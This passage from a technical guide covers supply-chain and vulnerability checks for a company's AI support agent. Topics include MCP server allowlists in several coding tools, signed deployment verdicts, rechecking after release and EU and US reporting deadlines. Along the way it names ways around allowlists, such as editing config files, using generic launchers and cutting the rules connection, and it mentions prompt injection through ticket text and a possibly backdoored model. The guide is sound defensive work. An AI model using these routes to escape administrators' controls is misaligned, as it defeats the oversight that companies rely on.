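Claude Code would reject release 2025.7.1 because its command differs. It would also reject a command without the `--repository` setting, so a developer could not remove the restriction to one repository. The configuration does not check the digest of the downloaded package or fix the versions of its dependencies.

Without the first line, Claude Code merges the company's allowlist with each user's own, so a user can approve more servers. Claude Code also ignores environment variables when it compares commands, and some of these variables can change which code an approved server loads at start-up. An administrator can prevent this by defining the whole server, including its variables, in a file that users cannot change.

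Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* takes nearly the opposite approach. Amp blocks servers that set such variables, and blocks launch options that would fetch the package from another source. But approval covers every version of a package, so Amp would run both the vulnerable mcp-server-git 2025.7.1 and the fixed release.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* documents an approved entry for a local server in Codex as a name and a command, without arguments. If a company approves a general launcher such as `uvx` as the command, a user might be able to run any package under the approved name.

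GitHub also lets a company restrict Copilot to servers listed in the company's own MCP registry. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends against relying on this restriction, because it matches only names or identifiers and users can bypass it by editing a configuration file.

Even a strict allowlist covers only the clients and machines that enforce it. GitHub notes that if an administrator distributes Copilot's settings as a file, machines that do not receive the file have no restrictions. According to VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, the editor can also run Claude and Codex, which do not enforce Copilot's managed settings. VS Code therefore disables both by default when such settings apply. An administrator can permit them again, but their sessions then run without Copilot's MCP allowlist.

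Users may also mistake a blocked server for a broken one. In Claude Code, some servers disappear without any message that company policy is the reason, and Anthropic advises administrators to tell users beforehand. In OpenAI's *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml*, a note on a change to Codex, the developer considered refusing to start the program if the user had configured an unapproved server. The developer chose instead to disable only that server, which is less disruptive but easier to overlook.

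### How a signed verdict travels with the agent

The pipeline produces its deployment decision on one machine, but the agent may start weeks later on another. Signing the decision lets the cluster confirm it without repeating every lookup.

A common format for such statements is the in-toto attestation. It has a subject, which identifies the files by digest, and a predicate, which contains the claims about them. Xygeni describes a type of predicate for vulnerability scans that records the scanner, the databases it used, the results and the time of the scan.

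For the verdict itself, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing the way organisations build software, defines a verification summary. For the example agent it could contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Digests of the container image, the configuration file and the inventory |
| Verifier | The company's pipeline gate |
| Time verified | 4 December 2026, 14:00 UTC |
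| Resource | The place from which the cluster fetches the agent |
| Policy | Location and digest of the Rego file |
| Input attestations | Digests of the scan results and other evidence |
| Verification result | PASSED |
| Verified levels | A label that the company defines for its own rules |

The verdict is tied to the configuration file's digest because that file names the main model and the ticketing server. The image contains neither, so its digest alone would not be enough. If somebody changes the model's name in the file after the check, the file's digest no longer matches and the verdict no longer applies.

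Before the agent starts, the cluster checks that:

1. the signature comes from a key the company trusts
2. the digests in the subject match the files it is about to run
3. the statement is a verification summary in the expected version of the format
4. the named verifier is the one that should hold that key
5. the resource is the expected one, so nobody has reused a verdict meant for another purpose
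6. the result is PASSED
7. the verified level is the one the company requires

The format allows only PASSED and FAILED, with no "warn" result. The company can issue PASSED and put the warnings in an extra field, but other software must ignore fields it does not recognise, so people using other tools may never see them. The company should also require the time of verification, which has been optional since version 1.1 of the format, because a verdict on known vulnerabilities becomes less reliable over time.

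Recording the policy's digest shows which version of the rules the agent passed. A commercial product from Gradle adds the digest automatically. The signed attestation can be stored beside the image or on disk. GitHub's command-line tool, for instance, can fetch attestations from GitHub, an image registry or, for offline use, a local file, according to its openSUSE manual page.

A signature cannot show that the gate worked properly. SLSA warns that a verification summary gives no protection if somebody, such as a malicious employee, has compromised the verifier. Anyone who can edit the Rego file or use the signing key can pass any agent, so the company should give these two powers to different people.

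### When a database cannot be reached

If a vulnerability database does not respond, the result for each affected component is unknown. Treating a failed request as an empty answer is dangerous because it makes the agent appear to have no known vulnerabilities.

Products handle lost connections differently. If a machine cannot reach the company's registry, Amp blocks every MCP server that the machine would start. Codex fetches rules from OpenAI's servers and uses a saved copy if it has a valid one. If the copy has expired and the request fails, Codex continues without those rules, so somebody who can block the connection can remove the restrictions once the copy expires. A company can avoid this by also installing the rules as a file on each machine. For cluster admission, Big Bang waits up to 30 seconds for an answer and by default refuses to start the program if none arrives.

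Blocking is safer against an attacker who cuts the connection on purpose. The drawback is that a short outage at a public database could stop the company from releasing an urgent fix, or from restarting an agent that crashed. The example company reduces this problem in three ways:

- It keeps a local copy of each database and uses it if the copy is less than 24 hours old. Between one and seven days, every lookup that relies on the copy causes a warning. After seven days, the gate blocks new releases.
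- The cluster checks only the signed verdict, so a restart needs no database as long as the verdict is recent enough.
- If an urgent fix cannot wait, somebody can grant an exception for that release, with an expiry date a few days away.

The limits of 24 hours and seven days are judgements. A company whose agents face the public internet might reasonably choose shorter ones.

### How often gates block or get overridden

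Some products measure this for their customers. GitHub can block uploads of code that contains passwords or keys, and an organisation can require developers to request approval to bypass the block. GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests* (2024) announced counts of these requests by outcome and the average time to review them. It gives no typical rates, and rates for password checks would be a doubtful guide to those for agent component checks.

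Scanner tests suggest that the share of MCP servers blocked depends heavily on the blocking rule. Requiring a clean result from all six scanners that Ananto and colleagues compared would block about ten times as large a share of servers as blocking only those with serious problems in Kraishan's scan. However, the two studies covered different servers.

A company can measure its own rejection rate before it enforces a policy. Chainguard's policies have a trial mode that allows every download and records which ones the policy would have rejected. The log counts repeated downloads of the same image only once a day, so the figures show how many images a rule affects but understate how often it would block people.

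After that, the share of blocks that end in an exception is probably the most useful figure. If it is high, the rule may be too strict, or reviewers may be approving requests without reading them. The company can estimate how many agents avoid the gate by listing the running agents and counting those without a valid signed verdict.

### The example agent's full result

The company applies its rules on 4 December 2026. For this example, we assume that KEV lists none of the three flaws in mcp-server-git. The scan also finds two flaws in the orchestration library's dependencies, and nobody has worked out yet whether an attacker could reach them. The library's project, the MCP project, the ticketing vendor and the model provider are all on the approved list. The vendor has confirmed in writing that its server uses no outside model.

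| Component | KEV | Reachable flaw with a fix | Revoked checkpoint | Suppliers | Banned dataset | Known licences | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration library | Pass | Unknown | – | Pass | – | – | Warn |
| mcp-server-git 2025.7.1 | Pass | **Fail** | – | Pass | – | – | **Block** |
| Ticketing server | Unknown | Unknown | – | Pass | – | – | Warn |
| Ticket classifier | – | – | **Unknown** | **Fail** | Unknown | Fail | **Block** |
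| Main model, "latest" | – | – | **Unknown** | Pass | Unknown | Fail | **Block** |
| Support archive | – | – | – | Pass | Unknown | **Fail** | **Block** |

The verdict is block because five of the 20 results, shown in bold, block the agent. Of the rest, eight cause warnings and seven are passes. The main model's checkpoint result is unknown only because "latest" does not identify a specific model to look up. The classifier's is unknown because its base model's page has disappeared.

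If the company wants to keep all six components, the smallest set of changes that gets the agent through is three changes to the agent and two exceptions:

1. **Upgrade mcp-server-git to 2025.12.18.** This fixes all three flaws. The git_init tool disappears, but the agent only reads repositories and does not need it. The list of tools is now different, so somebody has to review it and record a new digest.
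2. **Replace "latest" with a dated model name.** The company can then check that model against the provider's retirement tables and notices. It finds no withdrawal, so the result becomes a pass.
3. **Delete the public posts with no known source from the support archive.** Both of the archive's data results then become passes.
4. **Grant two exceptions for the ticket classifier**, one for the possible withdrawal of its base model and one for the base model's unapproved developer. Both expire on 1 March 2027, by which time the replacement should be ready.

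The exceptions are the most debatable part of the decision. Nobody knows why the base model disappeared, and the reason could be a backdoor. The company accepts this risk because it runs the classifier on its own servers from safetensors files, the classifier can return only labels from a fixed list, and staff can correct those labels. If the original developer replies that the weights are unsafe, the owner has to end the exceptions early. A more cautious company would avoid the exceptions by removing the classifier and sorting tickets by hand for three months.

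The second run has 11 passes and nine warnings, so the verdict is warn and the agent can go live:

| Component | Remaining warnings |
|---|---|
| Orchestration library | Two dependency flaws that somebody still has to assess |
| Ticketing server | Both vulnerability rules still return unknown |
| Ticket classifier | Two results under exceptions, and two about undisclosed training data |
| Main model | Two about undisclosed training data |

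The company can attach a warranty from the model provider to the record, but the main model's warnings would remain because the model's list of datasets would still be incomplete. The dependency flaws are the easiest to resolve. If an attacker could reach one of them and a fix exists, the next run will block the agent until the company upgrades the dependency.

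## Checking again after deployment

The verdict that lets the example agent go live is based on the databases, rules and components as they stood on 4 December 2026. Any of these can change the next day, even if the agent's own code doesn't. The company therefore has to decide what should trigger a new check and how quickly it can act on the result.

### What makes a verdict expire

A new advisory, a ban on a supplier or an expired exception doesn't change the components, so the company only has to rerun its rules on the stored inventory with updated lists. But if a model name now points to a different checkpoint, or a remote server offers different tools, the inventory is wrong. Someone then has to examine the component and correct the inventory before rerunning the rules.

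| What changes | Event that triggers a check | Schedule in case nobody notices the event |
|---|---|---|
| A new advisory covers a package | Database alert for a package in the inventory | Daily lookup of every component |
| A model name leads to a new checkpoint | The API returns a different exact name, or the provider announces a change | Daily set of test requests |
| A remote server changes its tools | The digest of the tool list differs | Daily request for the list, even if the agent is idle |
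| A ban covers a supplier | Somebody edits the approved list | Weekly look at official lists and court rulings |
| An exception lapses | The expiry date, with a reminder two weeks earlier | Daily run of the rules |

The ticket classifier's two exceptions end on 1 March 2027. If nobody has replaced the classifier by then, the agent's verdict changes from warn to block. The company has to decide in advance whether a lapsed exception stops a running agent or only blocks new releases. In this case, the company blocks new releases immediately and gives the owner two working days before taking the classifier offline, since staff can sort tickets by hand.

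An agent can most easily change unnoticed when it uses a floating model name, such as "latest". The example agent now uses a dated name, but the company's other agents may still use floating ones. Their orchestration code can compare the exact model name in each response with the one in the inventory and raise an alert as soon as they differ. Agents that use dated names need the same check, because a provider may redirect a retired name to a newer model instead of returning an error.

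This fails if the provider returns no exact name, or updates a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The company can then only look for a change in behaviour. It could send the model 200 old tickets every day and count how often it picks the right tool. If the usual score is 95%, chance alone moves the daily result by about 1.5 percentage points (one standard error), so the test would catch a fall to 90% but not one to 94%.

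Checking a remote server only at the start of each connection is no longer enough. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) explains that the July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions and the opening exchange between client and server. Any copy of a server can now answer any request. While a vendor is rolling out an update, one copy might offer the old tools and another the new ones, so a mismatch could appear and disappear within minutes. The host should compare the digest every time it fetches the tool list, and investigate any mismatch even if the next digest matches.

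A new revision of MCP is also a reason to review servers that have not changed. MCP launched with no login framework, and every revision since then has changed the rules (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). A server that followed the rules of early 2025 may lack protections that the current version requires.

### How long an agent stays exposed

After somebody publishes a vulnerability, the agent remains exposed for roughly this long:

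```
exposure = database delay     (until the scanner's database has usable data)
         + wait for a scan    (at most one full scan interval)
         + decision time      (until somebody chooses a response)
         + rollout time       (until every copy of the agent has the fix)
```

With illustrative numbers, in days:

| | Weekly scan | Daily scan |
|---|---|---|
| Database delay | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for a scan, at most | 7 | 1 |
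| Decision time | 2 | 2 |
| Rollout time | 1 | 1 |
| **Longest exposure** | **11** | **5** |
| **Average exposure** | **7.5** | **4.5** |

Assuming advisories arrive at random, the average wait is half the scan interval. Once the company scans daily, deciding within a few hours would save nearly two days, whereas scanning every hour would save at most one.

The database delay can be longer than all the other delays combined. For CVE-2025-68144 in mcp-server-git, a company that relied on the NVD's product names would have waited 118 days for usable data. It would have been exposed for up to 122 days with daily scans, or 128 with weekly ones.

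Companies often take far longer to fix a flaw than to find it. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to do so was 43 days. If a company takes 43 days to fix a flaw, scanning daily instead of weekly gets the fix in place at most six days sooner.

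### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from the publication of the CVE to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. A weekly scan seems to leave plenty of time to find a flaw exploited that late, but for about 116 of the flaws (23.43%), the first evidence dates from the day of publication or earlier.

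Scanning more often would not have helped with those 116 if the scanner waited for a CVE, but some of them were already public. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws appeared in public advisories, then came under attack, and only later received a CVE (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*). A company that also follows its suppliers' advisories can therefore respond to a few of them sooner.

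VulnCheck also counted roughly 200 CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. If that number includes the 116, about 84 came under attack during the following month, and faster scanning matters most for these. If the attacks were spread evenly over the month, cutting the average exposure from 7.5 to 4.5 days would mean that about eight more flaws worldwide were fixed before attackers exploited them. The real gain is probably larger, because attacks tend to cluster soon after publication, but a single agent contains few of the affected products. The main reason to run lookups daily is that they take almost no resources.

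*Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that the security company Qualys put the average time to exploitation at minus one day, meaning one day before disclosure. This doesn't contradict VulnCheck's median, because a few flaws that attackers used for months before disclosure can pull an average below zero.

It is also unclear whether attackers are getting faster overall. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) shows that the share of flaws exploited by publication day rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of new high-severity and critical flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. In a later quarterly report, Rapid7 counted 8,539 new flaws of that severity, twice as many as a year earlier, but the number newly exploited held steady at about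 40.

Few of these figures concern agents. A third of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's data were in systems for managing website content, and 28 were in AI products, so the timing for agent components could be quite different.

### Finding every affected agent

A company with 60 agents doesn't need to scan all 60 whenever somebody reports a flaw. It can search the inventories it saved when it deployed them. CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* describes this as a significant improvement in response time over organisations that have no SBOMs. If the company loads its inventories into one database table, the search is short:

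```sql
SELECT agent, owner, version
FROM   running_components
WHERE  package = 'pkg:pypi/mcp-server-git';
```

A program then compares each version with the affected range and sends a finding to each owner. The remaining agents need no new scan.

The table has to describe what is running now. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every release, but an old release may still be running in another office months later. The company should therefore keep each release's inventory until the last copy stops running.

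After a supplier is banned, the company searches other columns for that supplier, including as the developer of a base model. After a model is withdrawn, the company searches for the digest of the model's weights and for every model that lists the withdrawn one as an ancestor.

The search misses anything that arrived after the company made the inventory. This matters most for coding agents, which can install packages while they work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for such agents. An agent can install packages from the level at which it runs commands itself, and one level higher a person reviews only the finished result. The company can route all installations through its internal registry, which adds each package to the table as the agent fetches it.

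### Choosing a response

Updating is usually the best response, but it isn't always the fastest, and it does not undo an attack that has already succeeded.

| Response | When it fits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Update the component | A fixed release exists | Anything an attacker has already taken |
| Disable one tool | The agent can manage without the vulnerable tool | Flaws in the server's other tools |
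| Replace the model | A checkpoint is withdrawn or has changed | The new model needs its own check |
| Revoke credentials | An attacker may have read a token or key | The flaw that exposed it |
| Stop the agent | There are signs of an attack, or no other control blocks the path | Jobs the agent has already started on other systems |

Disabling a tool can take minutes, because the company only has to make the host reject calls to it. Disabling git_init in mcp-server-git would have removed the danger from its flaw before anybody tested the new release. Replacing a model takes longer unless the company has already tested the agent with a second one.

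Revoking a credential works only if services stop accepting it. The service that issued a token can often refuse it, but some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer, so short lifetimes are safer. Dhamsania warns against loading credentials when a server starts, arguing that a token in the memory of a running process cannot be meaningfully revoked. That slightly overstates the problem, but after issuing a new token, the company does have to restart any server that loaded the old one.

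If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company should save evidence before it restarts anything. Inside Privacy summarises CISA's guidance for US agencies, whose deadlines run from when a flaw is added to KEV. Staff have two hours to decide whether the flaw needs an urgent response. By the end of the first day, they collect data that would disappear at shutdown, then install the fix and start isolating affected systems. They analyse the evidence on the second day and report on the third. For an agent, the evidence should include the model's inputs and the record of tool calls, because the text that triggered an attack may exist nowhere else.

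### When the update itself is malicious

An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a harmful release, label it an urgent security fix and count on companies to install it quickly. A package's good history offers limited protection, as the postmark-mcp case showed.

A minimum age for new releases, often seven days, gives researchers and automated scanners time to examine them. The delay would protect nobody if every company waited without examining the releases, but security companies reduce this problem by scanning new packages on the day of publication.

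The delay conflicts with the aim of fixing flaws quickly, but it adds less than seven days because it overlaps with the other steps. Suppose the maintainers publish a fix on the same day as the advisory. With daily scans, the company is ready to install it on day 4 but waits until day 7, so it finishes on day 8 instead of day 5. With weekly scans, it may not be ready until day 10, when the release is already old enough. Weekly scanning therefore often causes a similar, unplanned delay.

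Rules can treat security fixes differently from routine releases:

```
if the release is at least 7 days old:
    install it after the normal checks

else if a reviewed advisory names it as the fix
        for a flaw in the version now running,
        and attackers exploit the flaw or could reach it in this agent:
    compare the old and new code, run the normal checks, then install it

else:
    wait until the release is 7 days old
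```

The advisory has to come from a vulnerability database, because an attacker who controls a package can write anything in its release notes. Even a genuine advisory does not show that the fixed release is clean, so somebody still compares the code. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, similarly applies its optional waiting period to routine updates but not to security updates.

The two fixes for mcp-server-git show how much the delay from a strict seven-day rule can vary. Release 2025.12.18 came out a day after the advisories, so the rule would have kept it out until 25 December. Release 2025.9.25 was already 83 days old when the git_init advisory appeared, so the rule would no longer have held it back.

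A temporary control often removes the conflict. If the host can reject calls to the vulnerable tool today, the company can hold the new release for the full seven days with little risk.

### The EU's reporting deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting exploited flaws. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms, and Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that the website for submitting reports is running. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives manufacturers three deadlines for a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting:

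- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available

The duty also covers products that were on the market before it began, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), although most of the Act's other obligations start on 11 December 2027. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. A customer's complaint can start the 24-hour reporting period, so the period may begin when the example company tells a supplier about an attack on the supplier's software.

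The example company has no such duty, because it runs its agent for its own staff and does not supply it to anyone. NCSC Ireland writes that "all entities" must report, but the Commission's page names manufacturers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act generally does not cover software that runs remotely, because a user has to receive the software and operate it on their own side. The ticketing server and the main model are probably outside the Act for the same reason. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes organisations that support open-source projects as covered only "once applicable".

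The reports go to national response teams and ENISA. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users but sets no deadline in hours, so the company still needs its own daily lookup.

### US federal deadlines

The order that CISA issued in June 2026, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, sets deadlines for installing fixes. Federal civilian agencies must follow them from 7 December 2026. The old directive gave nearly every KEV entry the same deadline. The new one turns its four criteria into yes-or-no questions about exposure, KEV listing, automated attacks and total control of the system. Tenable describes the resulting deadlines as follows:

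| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | In KEV and gives total control |
| 3 days | Not yet in KEV, but exposed, automatable and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other KEV entries |
| 60 days | Not exposed, automatable, gives partial control |
| Next system upgrade | None of the four conditions applies |

The law firm Wiley's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), mentions the first deadline only for flaws that meet all four conditions, so an agency should rely on the directive's own table. The alert calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch.

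CISA's trial at one large agency put only 1% of findings in the three-day group and more than 60% in the group that can wait for an upgrade. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, nevertheless expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that all agencies can meet them. His view could be consistent with the trial, since 1% of a very large number of findings is still a lot of urgent work. CISA already sets deadlines this short. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, reported one that was two days away.

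The directive does not directly bind private companies, but contracts can extend it to firms that run systems for an agency. From the same date, matching rules apply to cloud services certified by FedRAMP, the programme that approves them for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) gives services with a corrective plan until 7 March 2027 to comply, and will then revoke the certification of any that still don't.

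| Who runs the agent | EU reporting duty | US deadlines for fixes |
|---|---|---|
| A private company, for its own staff | No | No |
| A company that sells it in the EU as software to install | Yes, as manufacturer | Only through a contract |
| A company that offers it only as an online service | Generally no | Through FedRAMP certification or a contract |
| A US federal civilian agency, for its own staff | No | Yes |

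The example company could still adopt the US deadlines, since CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every CVE. But it should change the question about exposure. The directive counts a system as exposed if outsiders can reach it at a network address. The support agent has no public address, but an attacker can reach its model by getting text into a ticket. The company therefore treats any agent that reads text from outsiders as exposed.
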